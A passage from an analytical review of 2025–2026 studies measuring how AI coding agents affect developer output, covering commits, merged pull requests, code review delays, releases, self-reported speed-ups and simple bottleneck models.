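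Although the wider analysis covers tens of thousands of developers, the main comparison is between 24 organisations that used the agent and eight that didn't. With a comparison group that small, a few unusual companies could change the result considerably. The study came out a few days before Opus 4.5, so it describes earlier models. The 39% gain it found is close to the one for Copilot's interactive agent in Demirer and colleagues' data, but Sarkar counted merged pull requests, while Demirer and colleagues counted commits.

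Early gains faded quickly in a study of open-source projects that adopted Cursor. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) matched 806 projects whose developers had saved a Cursor configuration file between January 2024 and March 2025 with 1,380 similar projects that hadn't. Most were small, with a median of three contributors. The researchers used the months without Cursor, in both groups, to predict what each Cursor project would have done without it, then compared the prediction with what happened.

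Projects had 55% more commits in the first month after adopting Cursor and 14.5% more in the second, but no significant gain after that. Averaged over the whole period after adoption, commits rose by 2.6%, which could easily be due to chance. Cognitive complexity, a score of how hard code is to understand, rose by 42% and stayed high. Warnings from an automatic code checker rose by 30%.

Much of that increase came from projects having more code. After accounting for the growth in size, He and colleagues still found that projects with Cursor were about 9% more complex than comparable ones, but they found no separate effect on warnings.

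More complex code could explain the fading gains, if developers had to spend longer working around it. The researchers tested this by estimating how complexity in one month affects the amount of new code in the next. Their coefficient implies that doubling complexity cuts new code by 39%. (The paper gives 64.5%, which is the rise needed to make up for that fall.) By the same arithmetic, the 42% rise in complexity would cut new code by about 22%, far too little to cancel the gain they attribute to Cursor. They agree that complexity alone probably doesn't explain the decline.

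The researchers think many developers were excited by Cursor, became frustrated with its mistakes and then stopped using it. The gain in output persisted in months when people were still editing their Cursor settings. This fits the researchers' explanation, though people are also more likely to edit settings when they are busy. The researchers couldn't see how much anyone used Cursor or which models developers chose. They warn that the tools were changing fast and that the results may not last.

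If people had lost interest, a better model might bring them back, and the gains could return. If the projects had already taken the easiest gains from AI, a newer tool would add less. Three of the same researchers tested the second idea in *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026). They compared projects whose first visible AI tool was a coding agent with projects that had already used an AI editor such as Cursor or Copilot. Most adopted an agent between April and July 2025, and the data run to November.

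Commits rose by 36% on average where the agent came first and by 3% where an AI editor came first. In the editor-first group, commits rose briefly by 16% to 28% but were about 35% lower by the sixth month. Code complexity rose in both groups, by 35% and 43%.

The 3% is uncertain because it comes from only 117 projects and 73 comparisons. Its 95% interval runs from about −14% to +23%, while the interval for the 36% runs from about 23% to 51%. The two groups probably differed, but earlier AI use may not be the reason. The projects with AI editors were larger and more popular, with a median of 740 pull requests against 122, and maintainers of a busy project have less capacity to review many new changes. Complexity in that group was also rising two months before the projects adopted agents, which Agarwal and colleagues call concerning, so some of the rise they attribute to agents may have had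 another cause.

| Study | When developers or projects adopted | Early gain in commits | Later gain in commits |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues, Cursor | January 2024 to March 2025 | +55% in month 1 | None significant after month 2 |
| Agarwal and colleagues, agent was first AI tool | Mostly April to July 2025 | +111% in the month of adoption | Still above the starting level; +36% on average |
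| Agarwal and colleagues, AI editor came first | Mostly April to July 2025 | +16% to +28% in the first three months | About −35% by month 6 |
| Demirer and colleagues, interactive agents | February to December 2025 | +115% in weeks 1–10 | +109% in weeks 21–30 |

Novelty clearly matters, since almost every group in these studies shows a burst of activity at the start. The studies differ on how much of the increase remains afterwards, partly because the researchers counted different things. Agarwal et al. and He et al. followed projects, while Demirer et al. followed people. If a developer uses an agent to start two new projects and neglects an old one, her own output rises but the old project's commits fall.

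Measured gains also depend on the comparison group. The two project studies compared adopters with other projects from the same months, some of which were probably using AI without leaving a visible trace. This tends to understate AI's effect, and as AI spread, the gap between the groups would have shrunk even if the tools remained just as effective. Demirer and colleagues avoided this problem by using a comparison from a year earlier, but their estimates include anything else that raised output in the meantime, so they tend to overstate AI's effect if output was rising anyway.

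The models differ too. Most of the Cursor projects adopted the tool before Claude Code existed, and the comparison of agents with AI editors ended the month Anthropic released Opus 4.5, so neither study can show whether gains that had faded returned with better models. Demirer and colleagues' early adopters are the only group here whose commits cover the weeks before and after the Opus 4.5 release, and their data end in early 2026.

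## Whether more code became more shipped software

Extra commits matter to users only if they lead to software users can run. Three studies from 2026 tracked AI-assisted work past the commit. At Microsoft, engineers who took up command-line agents merged about 24% more pull requests. In data from hundreds of other companies, agents raised the amount of code far more than the number of finished tasks. On GitHub, developers with interactive agents changed about eight times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have, but published only 20% more releases.

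### Merged pull requests at Microsoft

In early 2026 Microsoft offered its engineers two command-line agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI. Murphy-Hill and colleagues tracked the use of both from 5 January to 29 April. They stopped there because Microsoft announced soon afterwards that it would withdraw Claude Code from most engineers, and people switching to Copilot CLI would have looked like new adopters.

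To estimate what adopters would have merged without the agents, the researchers first selected engineers who used either tool between 5 and 11 January and had merged at least two pull requests in a four-week period before that. For comparison, they sampled engineers who created pull requests but never used either tool. They randomly split this sample into ten groups and calculated how many pull requests each group merged per person each day.

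The study used 461 days of data from before the rollout to model how the adopters' daily output rose and fell with that of the ten groups. It then predicted the adopters' output over the next 115 days from the groups' output in the same period. For example, if the adopters had typically merged 1.2 times as many pull requests per person as the groups, and the groups merged 0.5 per person per day after the rollout, the model would predict 0.6 for the adopters. If the adopters actually merged 0.75, the gain would be 25%.

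Adding command-line agents to the Copilot tools that engineers already had in their code editors produced an estimated gain of 24.0% over the whole period, with a 95% interval of 14.5% to 33.7%. The gain was 29.4% in February and 20.0% in March and April, but the intervals for these two estimates overlap widely. Murphy-Hill and colleagues conclude that the effect lasted, unlike the gains in the open-source projects that adopted Cursor. A slow decline would also fit the figures, and four months is too short to tell.

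Because engineers chose whether to use the agents, the researchers repeated the analysis as if the rollout had happened on 6 October 2025. The estimated change was −1.1%, with an interval from −10.6% to +8.6%, so the adopters were not already pulling ahead in the autumn. But the check can't rule out that some of them were about to start a coding-heavy project in January, which would have raised their output with or without an agent.

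The study's data on who tried Copilot CLI help a little with this. An engineer's odds of trying it were 216% higher if more than a quarter of the people under the same senior manager had recently used it than if none had. The odds were only 34% higher for engineers who had been creating at least two pull requests a week than for those who had created none. If most engineers tried it because their colleagues did, fewer would have done so because they expected to be busy. But colleagues often work on the same product, so a whole team may have started using the tool at the beginning of a busy period.

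Adopters may also have affected the comparison group. If non-adopters spent more time reviewing the extra pull requests, they had less time to write their own code and merged fewer pull requests than they would have without the rollout. In that case, the 24% figure is too high.

Murphy-Hill and colleagues also compared different weeks for the same adopter. Engineers merged 15% more pull requests in weeks when they used an agent on three days than in weeks when they didn't use one, and 50% more in weeks with five or more days of use. The researchers treat this as an association only. An engineer who spends a week in planning meetings will probably not use a coding agent much and will also merge little code, so the tool would seem to help even if it did nothing.

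The same method gave a gain of 24.9% in weeks with Copilot CLI and 11.4% in weeks with Claude Code. The researchers suggest that engineers used the two tools for different work, or that Copilot CLI fitted Microsoft's systems better. They work for Microsoft and point out that it owns GitHub, which makes Copilot. On GitHub, Demirer and colleagues found far larger gains for Claude Code than for Copilot's agent. The two studies used different methods and covered different people, so neither ranking is good evidence that one tool is better.

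### Code and finished tasks in hundreds of companies

A merged pull request has passed review, but it may be only part of a feature. Chen and Stratton could look beyond merged pull requests because their data come from Jellyfish, a company whose software tracks engineering teams' work in GitHub, Jira and calendars. The August 2026 version of their paper covers 718 firms and about 300 million work events from January 2021 to March 2026.

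Assistants, which suggest code or answer questions in a chat window, raised lines of code by 12%, commits by 9% and pull requests by 5%, but only the rise in commits was statistically significant. Agents raised lines of code by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%, and all three increases were statistically significant.

Resolved issues and completed epics both rose slightly with both kinds of tool, but chance could explain these increases. For agents, the data rule out a rise in output of more than 12%. Counting non-users as adopters probably lowers all these estimates, but it affects code and issues alike, so it doesn't explain the gap between them.

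A company might resolve the same number of issues and still get more done if each issue became larger. The researchers checked whether issues had grown, using a machine-learning model that predicts how long an engineer would need to resolve each one. The average predicted time didn't change after firms adopted AI.

Chen and Stratton revised the paper in November, using data up to August 2026. The revised version covers 655 firms and 720,542 engineers, according to both Software Architektur im Stream's *Produktivität mit KI* (2026), a German podcast, and Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*. Its gains from agents, as Woodruff reports them, are larger:

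| Change after firms adopted agents | August version (data to March 2026) | November version (data to August 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Resolved Jira issues | Not significant; more than 12% ruled out | +13.7%, borderline significant |

The new estimate for resolved issues is above the limit in the August version. Agents may have helped companies finish more work as the tools improved during 2026, but the set of firms also changed, so comparing the two versions doesn't isolate the effect of better tools. In the new data, the percentage rise in resolved issues is a little over a third of the rise in pull requests. The study no longer supports the claim that agents produce more code but no more finished work.

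Chen and Stratton also looked for effects on jobs. In the August version, agents had no detectable effect on a firm's total employment, measured from LinkedIn profiles, and the data rule out a fall of more than 2.9%. The estimate for engineers, whose jobs coding agents affect most directly, was also close to zero but much less precise, and a fall of up to 13.8% is still possible.

### Slower and stricter reviews

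Chen and Stratton attribute the gap between code and finished work to code review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, and reviewers asked for changes more often and wrote more comments. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an article written by AI, gives the August version's figures. Average review time rose by 49% and comments per pull request by 35%. The share of pull requests with changes requested rose by 12 percentage points from 13%.

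Suppose a firm used to open 100 pull requests a month, and reviewers sent 13 back for changes. With an agent it opens 123, and reviewers send back a quarter, or about 31. The number that pass without changes rises from 87 to 92, or about 6%. This is a rough calculation from averages, and most of the returned pull requests probably reach users eventually, but it shows how a large rise in pull requests can produce a small rise in finished work.

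The average pull request didn't get larger, which Pipeline Mag takes as a sign that agents' code needs more repair than people's code. Stricter approval rules could have the same effect. A junior engineer told the researchers that after AI-generated commits caused outages, the engineer's company began requiring a senior engineer's approval for AI-generated code. Only one person could approve changes on that engineer's project, and that person looked at the junior engineer's work about once a week.

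Woodruff reports that the pattern continued in the revised paper. A pull request now waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer to start, and the review took 58.5% longer. A review can stay open while people do other things, so these figures don't measure how many more hours reviewers worked. But firms did move people towards reviewing. Chen and Stratton estimate that labour spent on coding fell by 22.7% and labour spent on review rose by 43.4%. The number of bug reports per developer did not change significantly.

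Woodruff had expected overloaded reviewers to start approving changes without reading them, and took the bug figures as evidence that this had not happened at most firms. That is a fair reading, though, as Woodruff notes, firms that pay for an analytics service may be better organised than most. The paper has no data on outages, which often do more damage than the bugs people report.

Companies that build agents have the same problem. In a June 2026 talk, Fiona Fung, a director of engineering for Claude Code at Anthropic, said that writing code and tests rarely slowed her team any more, but verification, code review and security now did. O'Reilly's *coding was never a bottleneck* cites her remarks alongside data from CircleCI, a company that runs automated builds and tests. Across 28 million runs, developers were very active on their separate copies of the code, but the flow of changes into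 the main code was flat or falling.

### From lines of code to releases

Demirer and colleagues measured the gains at six stages of production for the same GitHub developers whose commits they had studied. These are the effects 21 to 30 weeks after adoption:

| Tool | Lines changed | Files | Commits | Pull requests | Projects worked on | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | +228% | +51% | +36% | +11% | +14% | +10% |
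| Interactive agents, all | +741% | +187% | +109% | +65% | +26% | +20% |
| Claude Code | +981% | +288% | +199% | +146% | +49% | +29% |
| GitHub Copilot's interactive agent | +471% | +106% | +43% | +21% | +11% | +1% |
| Codex users' own work | +793% | +186% | +94% | +62% | +15% | 0% |
| Autonomous agents' work | +658% | +52% | +34% | +72% | +14% | Not measured |

The gains shrink at nearly every stage from writing code to shipping software. The main exception is autonomous agents, which increase pull requests by a larger percentage than commits because they create pull requests themselves.

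Bottlenecks may not explain all of the shrinkage. Demirer and colleagues accept that agents' verbose code could inflate the counts of lines and files. Verbosity is a less likely explanation for the drop from commits to releases, since a release counts once however long its code is.

The 20% estimate for releases averages very different results. The estimates for Copilot's interactive agent and for Codex are close to zero, with wide margins of error, while Claude Code's is 29%, with a 95% interval from about 17% to 41%. The average also includes people who used GitHub's autonomous agent, and the researchers can't separate an autonomous agent's contribution to a release from the developer's own, so some of the 20% may come from autonomous agents.

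Releases also take time. The effect grew gradually over the 30 weeks and could still have been growing when the measurements ended. The estimate leaves out people who used an agent to publish their first piece of software, because the sample excludes anyone without recent releases.

Those first-time publishers may be part of the reason that app stores are getting more new software. The number of new iPhone apps was between 30,000 and 50,000 a month from 2023 to early 2025, then climbed to about 100,000 by April 2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from around 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 by mid-2026. New Google Play apps had a long decline to about 42,000 a month in January 2025, then recovered to about 60,000. SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, showed no increase.

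People didn't use new software more. Demirer and colleagues added up the ratings (for iPhone apps) or downloads (for Android apps and Chrome extensions) that each month's new releases received in their first three months. Between 2024 and 2025, the totals were roughly stable for iPhone and Android apps and kept falling for Chrome extensions. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%.

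Demirer and colleagues conclude that most of the extra apps are not reaching users, and that consumers didn't gain from finding apps better suited to them. The second conclusion goes too far. If the number of new iPhone apps doubles from 100 to 200 while the share with at least ten ratings falls from 21% to 14%, the number with at least ten ratings still rises from 21 to 28. Users may be spreading the same attention over more apps, and some may have found one they prefer. The researchers acknowledge that ratings and downloads are imperfect measures of value. They also can't tell whether the new apps are worse or whether people have no more time to discover them.

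### A model of the bottleneck

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which every stage combines the output of the previous stage with further effort. To produce a pull request, for example, a developer needs commits, but also time to organise, check and explain them. The model calculates output at stage s as:

y(s) = [α × y(s−1)^ρ + (1−α) × e(s)^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ−1)/σ

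Here y(s−1) is the previous stage's output, e(s) is the effort at this stage, and α sets their relative weights. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is close to zero, the inputs are needed in nearly fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and wheels, where extra frames are useless without more wheels. If σ is above 1, a large supply of one input can largely replace the other.

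Now suppose AI multiplies the previous stage's output by A while the effort at this stage stays the same. Dividing the new output by the old gives the pass-through, the factor by which this stage's output rises:

pass-through = [θA^ρ + (1−θ)]^(1/ρ)

The new term, θ, is the share of the bracket in the first formula that came from the previous stage before AI arrived. When the previous stage's output grows by 1%, this stage's output grows by roughly θ%.

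If σ is 0.25, as the researchers estimate, and θ is assumed to be 0.5 for simplicity, then ρ is (0.25 − 1) / 0.25 = −3. If AI doubles the amount of code, A is 2 and A^ρ is 1/8, so the bracket is 0.5 × 0.125 + 0.5 = 0.5625. Raising that to the power −1/3 gives 1.21, a gain of 21% at the next stage. Using 1.21 as the new A gives 1.09, a gain of 9% at the stage after that.

As A grows without limit, A^−3 shrinks to zero, the bracket falls to 0.5, and the pass-through approaches 1.26. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise the next stage's output by at most 26%, because the people working there would have no more time than before.

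This ceiling depends heavily on σ, as the same calculation with other values shows:

| σ (with θ = 0.5) | Gain at the next stage if code doubles | Gain at the next stage with unlimited code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 100% |
| 0.75 | 39% | 700% |
| 1 | 41% | No limit |

The choice of σ makes a moderate difference when the amount of code doubles, but it determines nearly the whole result when the gains are very large. Small errors in estimating σ therefore greatly affect predictions about much more capable tools.

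Demirer and colleagues estimated both parameters from the autocomplete results, because autocomplete helps only with writing lines and any later gain must have passed through the stages in between. The best fit was θ of about 0.75 and σ of about 0.25. They then asked what the formula would predict for interactive agents if those, too, only wrote lines. Starting from the measured gain in lines and applying the formula stage by stage gives these figures:

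| Stage | Autocomplete, measured | Autocomplete, formula | Interactive agents, measured | Interactive agents, formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files | +51% | +54% | +187% | +58% |
| Commits | +36% | +30% | +109% | +32% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +19% | +65% | +20% |
| Projects | +14% | +13% | +26% | +13% |
| Releases | +10% | +9% | +20% | +9% |

The formula fits the autocomplete figures fairly well because the researchers chose its parameters to match them, but it greatly underestimates the gains from interactive agents. With these parameters, a tool that only wrote code could raise releases by at most about 9%, however many lines it wrote, but the measured gain from interactive agents is 20%. Demirer and colleagues infer that these agents also help at later stages, for example by summarising changes and preparing commits. Developers may also have moved some of the time they saved on coding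 to later stages, which the formula doesn't allow for because it keeps human effort fixed.

The estimate of σ is less certain than the formula makes it look. It comes from five data points for one tool, and the researchers assumed that θ and σ are the same at every stage. The steepest drop, from a 228% gain in lines to 51% in files, strongly influences the result, and line counts are the least reliable measure in the study. The researchers argue that long-winded code isn't a problem for autocomplete because developers accept or reject each suggestion, but a developer may well accept a longer version than she would have typed. They call their production function "highly stylized" and the calibration suggestive.

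The model is most useful for showing that the stage at which a tool helps matters as much as how much it helps. With σ = 0.25 and θ = 0.5, a tool that doubles lines of code raises releases, which come five stages later, by less than 1%, while a tool that doubles finished pull requests, two stages before release, raises them by 9%.

### What could loosen the limit

In Demirer and colleagues' model, an agent's output counts only after a person has checked it, so usable output is the smaller of what the agent produces and what people can review. Suppose an agent opens 40 pull requests a day and a team has five hours a day to review them. If each takes 20 minutes to check, the team can use 15. If the agent's code improves enough to be checked in ten minutes, the team can use 30. In either case, having the agent open 80 pull requests a day would not increase usable output, because review time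 is the limit.

Improving the quality of code would therefore help more than writing it faster. Later models probably do write better code, but most of the evidence is about older ones. Demirer and colleagues' estimates for agents cover February to December 2025, and Opus 4.5 was available only for the last few weeks of that period. Murphy-Hill and colleagues name the tools their engineers used in early 2026 but not the models. Chen and Stratton's averages mix every agent that firms adopted up to the end of the data. The averages' move from March to August 2026 coincided with larger gains at every stage that Woodruff reports.

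There is some evidence that better tools have not yet removed the bottleneck. In the May version of the study by Demirer and colleagues, cumulative gains were 180% in commits, 50% in projects and 30% in releases. Pipeline Mag reports gains of 240%, 80% and 30% in their larger sample of more than 500,000 GitHub developers. If Pipeline Mag's figures are right, the gains in commits and projects have grown but the gain in releases has not.

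AI can also do some of the reviewing. Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* cites GitHub's report that its Copilot reviewer has run more than 60 million reviews, and that an agent takes part in more than one in five reviews on the site. Nearly 80% of the firms in Chen and Stratton's data had used AI review tools by March 2026, but according to Pipeline Mag these tools commented on only 10.8% of pull requests and wrote 23.3% of review comments.

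Vendors report much better results. Ng, an engineer at Jellyfish, which supplied Chen and Stratton's data, reports in *At Jellyfish, Turning On AI Code Review Doubled Our PR Throughput* that pull requests doubled and stayed at that level for at least nine months, with 39% fewer changes requested. But users' pull requests were also 82% smaller than non-users'. If users opened twice as many, they changed only about a third as much code as non-users. Smaller changes are easier to review, so the team may well have worked better, but the doubling doesn't measure how much more it built.

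Companies can also move labour from coding to review, as the firms in Chen and Stratton's data did. This helps only up to a point because reviewers need to know the code. In the revised data, people already familiar with the code did 82.8% of reviews, so a firm can't quickly add review capacity by hiring. A team could instead spread knowledge of each part of the system among more people, write better automated tests, or let low-risk changes through with lighter checks.

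Chen and Stratton simulated how much these improvements could increase software output. In their model, output rises by 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off if review continues at its present pace. If review speeds up as fast as coding does, output rises by 341.4%. These projections extend five years beyond data that cover only a short period of agent use, so the contrast between them is more informative than either number. Woodruff worries that the larger figure will tempt managers to cut review short. A company that approves changes without reading them will see the same fall in approval times as one that has made careful review faster.

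### Whether issues and releases capture the value

Resolved issues and releases reflect what users receive better than lines of code do, but they miss some useful work. Murphy-Hill and colleagues surveyed 609 people who had attended an internal Microsoft event on agents. One engineer had used Copilot CLI to split a huge test project into five files, a change they would never have attempted before. Others mentioned documentation, prototypes and small tools for their teams. Such work can produce merged pull requests without resolving any issue that a product manager had recorded. If agents mainly made this kind of work easier, the number of resolved issues would stay flat even though the company benefited.

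The size of the gain is hard to establish. Tidying a test project may save engineers time for years, or nobody may have done it before because it wasn't worth doing. Chen and Stratton's check on the predicted length of issues covers only work that teams enter in Jira.

Release counts have different problems. A team that updates a website several times a day may never publish a numbered release, and a release that fixes one spelling mistake counts the same as one that adds a major feature. If agents let a company replace a spreadsheet with an internal program, neither GitHub releases nor app-store downloads will show it.

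Any of these counts becomes less informative when a company makes it a target. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) is a case study of a software company with several hundred engineers. In June 2025, its chief technology officer asked them to use AI to double productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. An engineer could reach that goal by splitting each change in two.

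## Self-reports, transcripts and AI companies' own figures in 2026

Researchers can run a survey or analyse session logs within weeks of a model's release, while studies like Chen and Stratton's take months. In 2026 METR surveyed technical workers and analysed its own staff's agent sessions, Anthropic published figures about its own code, and forecasters used both to make further estimates. The resulting multiples range from 1.4x to 13x, and most depend on a person's or a model's guess about how long the work would have taken without AI. For comparison, AI made the freelancers in the first Copilot trial about 2.3x as fast on a toy program, and Google's engineers about 1.2x as fast on a more realistic task.

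### METR's survey of technical workers

METR surveyed 349 people between February and April 2026, including 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. They had programmed for 12 years on average but had used coding agents for only seven months. Half regularly used Claude Code.

METR asked one question about speed and three about value, meaning whatever the respondent, the team or its leaders would find valuable. The first value question was how many months the respondent would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's. The second was how many copies of the respondent, all without AI, the team would have to hire as a replacement. The third called for a fraction of the value, so someone who answered "two months" to the first value question should have answered about a half.

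The median answers to the value questions ranged from 1.4x to 2x, and the median for speed was 3x. On one of the value questions, respondents put their gain at 1.3x in March 2025 and 2x in March 2026, and forecast 2.5x for March 2027.

Gains in speed can exceed gains in value because people use AI for jobs they would never have done by hand. METR imagines an academic who spends four hours of a 40-hour week getting AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long without it. Those four hours count as 120, so the week contains 156 hours of work and the speed multiple is 3.9x, even if the website adds little to the research. METR had expected a wider gap between speed and value than it found.

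METR gives several reasons to doubt the size of the reported gains. Its own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. They know about the perception gap in METR's first trial, and METR weakly favours the explanation that knowing this made their answers more accurate. Alternatively, they may have overcorrected, or their work may suit AI less well.

METR then examined the seven people who had claimed gains of at least 10x on two or more value questions. It could see public results from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Two others made claims that didn't match METR's sense of what agents could do. Only one seemed to have agents producing an impressive amount of work, and METR thought this was better described as a gain in speed or quantity than in value.

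The answers were also inconsistent. The question about months and the question about a fraction should have given nearly the same result, but the results clearly differed. METR removed ten respondents whose answers were badly inconsistent, and only about a third of all respondents had no inconsistencies.

The sample is another weakness. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and those who did may have thought about AI more than most or held unusual views on it. METR also recruited through its own networks, where people were much more willing to answer.

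METR's first trial was under way in March 2025, so the survey's figure for that month can be compared with a measurement. Developers in the trial thought AI had cut their time by 20%, a multiple of 1.25x, but it had slowed them to 0.84x. The 1.3x that survey respondents remember is close to what those developers believed. The respondents were mostly different people doing other kinds of work, so 1.3x could be right for them. But if people overrated AI in 2025, they may be doing so in 2026 too, and the reported rise from 1.3x to 2x depends on the assumption that their error stayed the same size.

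METR also asked what people would give up to keep AI tools for a month, and the median answer was 29% of their salary. METR considers this weak evidence of a large productivity gain. Claude Opus 4.6 estimated the salaries from each person's employer and location, some people offered more than their entire pay, and an employer gets most of the benefit of a more productive worker.

Another large survey moved the other way. Atlassian, which makes Jira, asks developers each year how much time AI saves them. The share saving ten or more hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year, according to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026). Someone who works 40 hours and saves ten has done 50 hours' work, a speed multiple of 1.25x. In the spring, METR's median respondent reported 3x. The two surveys are unlikely to both be right about developers in general.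 Atlassian asked about current savings in both years, whereas METR's respondents had to remember 2025. But a different mix of respondents could explain part of Atlassian's fall, and developers who now use AI all day may find it harder to estimate how long their work would have taken without it.

### Estimates from session transcripts

A coding agent records everything the developer types and everything the agent does, so researchers can in principle use these transcripts to estimate time savings without relying on anyone's memory. METR tried this with 5,305 Claude Code sessions that seven of its technical staff ran in January 2026.

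The sessions were long, so METR first had GPT-4o summarise the agent's actions while keeping the code changes. GPT-5 then read each shortened transcript, identified which requests had succeeded, and estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the background would have needed to produce the successful results by hand. METR instructed it to exclude work the user rejected or abandoned, time spent setting up agents, and fixes for trivial bugs the agent had introduced.

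METR calculated the time with AI by adding up the ten-minute windows in which a person typed at least one message, counting a window once even if they typed into several sessions. It then divided GPT-5's estimate of how long the results would have taken by hand by the time with AI, which gave a "time savings factor" for each person and day. For example, if someone typed in twelve windows, the time with AI was two hours, and if GPT-5 estimated eight hours by hand, the factor was 4x.

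| Staff member | Average number of main agents at once | Hours a day with Claude Code | Time savings factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.3 | 11.3 | 11.6x |
| B | 1.5 | 4.1 | 6.3x |
| C | 1.4 | 3.9 | 5.1x |
| D | 1.2 | 2.0 | 3.9x |
| E | 1.2 | 3.0 | 3.3x |
| F | 1.3 | 3.2 | 3.2x |
| G | 1.1 | 1.3 | 2.1x |

Allowing for day-to-day variation, the range across the seven people is about 1.5x to 13x. METR's researcher calls this a soft upper bound on their productivity gain and thinks the true gain was substantially lower.

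Staff member A's figures help to explain why. Taken literally, 11.3 hours a day at 11.6x is about 131 hours of an experienced engineer's work every day, or more than three working weeks. In the most extreme session, which had a factor of 196x, the user sent two messages asking the agent to compare 23 knowledge-graph tools with a specification. GPT-5 estimated that this would take 785 minutes by hand, but someone without an agent would probably have looked at three or four of the tools and picked one.

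METR found more of this in a small check. One staff member reviewed eight of their own pull requests and judged that three and a half were work they wouldn't have done without AI. Those made up about 47% of the estimated time to do all eight by hand. If that extra work were worth nothing, a factor of 4x would fall to 2.1x. It was presumably worth something, so the right figure for such a person would be between 2.1x and 4x.

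GPT-5's estimates were also too long in most of the cases METR could check. The researcher compared 34 of them with estimates by staff members, and they usually agreed within a factor of two or three. GPT-5 tended to count a task as successful when the user had quit. It couldn't detect that a session was a second attempt at something that had failed in an earlier one. It also based its estimates on a general "experienced software engineer", while METR's staff mostly do work they specialise in and would have finished sooner. When several staff members estimated their own factors for a few days, all their answers were below the method's figure.

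The bound covers only tasks that people chose to give to Claude Code, and they also do work that AI speeds up less or not at all. It is soft because it could be too low. A single short message counts as ten minutes of work, for example, and a person could save even more time with AI on something other than coding, though METR doubts that these seven did. Half an hour spent reading an agent's code without typing counts as no time, which pushes the bound up.

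People who ran more agents at once had higher factors. Staff member A often kept more than ten terminal sessions open and wrote detailed plans so that agents could work alone for one to three hours. METR's researcher thinks working this way may really save more time. If so, METR's trials, in which developers did one task at a time, could understate what AI can do. But running many agents also makes it easy to produce more work that nobody would otherwise have bothered to do.

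### Eight times as much code at Anthropic

The most widely discussed company figure of 2026 comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which reports that lines of code merged per engineer per day had reached eight times the 2024 level by the second quarter of 2026. The rate was flat from 2021 to 2024 and began to climb in 2025. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before Claude Code appeared in February 2025.

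Anthropic acknowledges that 8x is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, since it measures quantity rather than quality. The company also sells the tool. Anthropic describes the figure as what "the typical engineer" merged, but it is an average of all the code over everyone who contributed any in the previous twelve months. A few people with many agents could therefore account for a lot of the code.

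Some of the extra code was work that nobody would have done by hand. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. The fixes clearly had value, but Anthropic would not have paid an engineer for four years to make them.

In March 2026 Anthropic also polled 130 people on its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview, then its strongest model, as they would have without AI. Anthropic asked about projects respondents would have worked on anyway, which partly avoids counting low-value extra work as higher productivity. It expected the true gain to be somewhat lower.

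METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier survey of this kind in its May review of Anthropic's February risk report. It concluded that the survey gave little evidence about the level of risk, because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because people answer such questions inaccurately. METR counted fewer than 20 respondents in each of the surveys in Anthropic's reports on Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The March poll was much larger, but a larger sample doesn't correct a mistaken belief that most respondents share.

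Anthropic published better evidence in October. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools. Hiring more productive people therefore can't be the only reason the average rose, but the same employees might have improved anyway, or adopted new tools when they had a lot to produce. By August, interactive agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their week to read everything their agents wrote. Wilmers and colleagues identify human attention as the bottleneck, much as Chen and Stratton did with code review.

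Outside the AI companies, the reported increases are smaller. According to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026), Spotify more than doubled the number of changes it merged each month and had to review its quality and reliability controls as a result. Merged changes and lines of code are different units, and agents raise line counts far more than any other measure, so these two figures don't show how far ahead Anthropic is.

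### From code to research output

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to work out what the 8x implies about the total output of a researcher at Anthropic. Kwa assumed that AI didn't speed up the parts of the job other than coding, such as thinking, planning experiments and talking to colleagues.

His simplest model combines the two parts as

output = code^β × other work^(1−β)

where β is the share of working time that researchers spent on coding before AI. Kwa sets it at 0.5, roughly the median of what people told him was reasonable. If code rises by a factor of 8 and other work stays the same, output rises by 8^0.5, or 2.83x.

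The result depends heavily on β. It would be 4.3x if coding had taken 70% of the time, and less than 2x if coding had taken less than a third. At the 21% that Butler and colleagues cite for ordinary developers, it would be 1.5x, although researchers who train AI models probably spend more of their time on code. Kwa says a more thorough analysis should vary β.

He did vary σ, the elasticity of substitution that Demirer and colleagues' model also uses, here between code and other work. Kwa found that it made surprisingly little difference:

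| σ | How much faster researchers must be coding | Share of time they now spend coding | Kwa's gain in output | Gain if they still spent half their time coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114x | 3.5% | 2.56x | 1.34x |
| 0.5 | 23x | 17% | 2.75x | 1.78x |
| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.83x | 2.83x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x | 3.66x |

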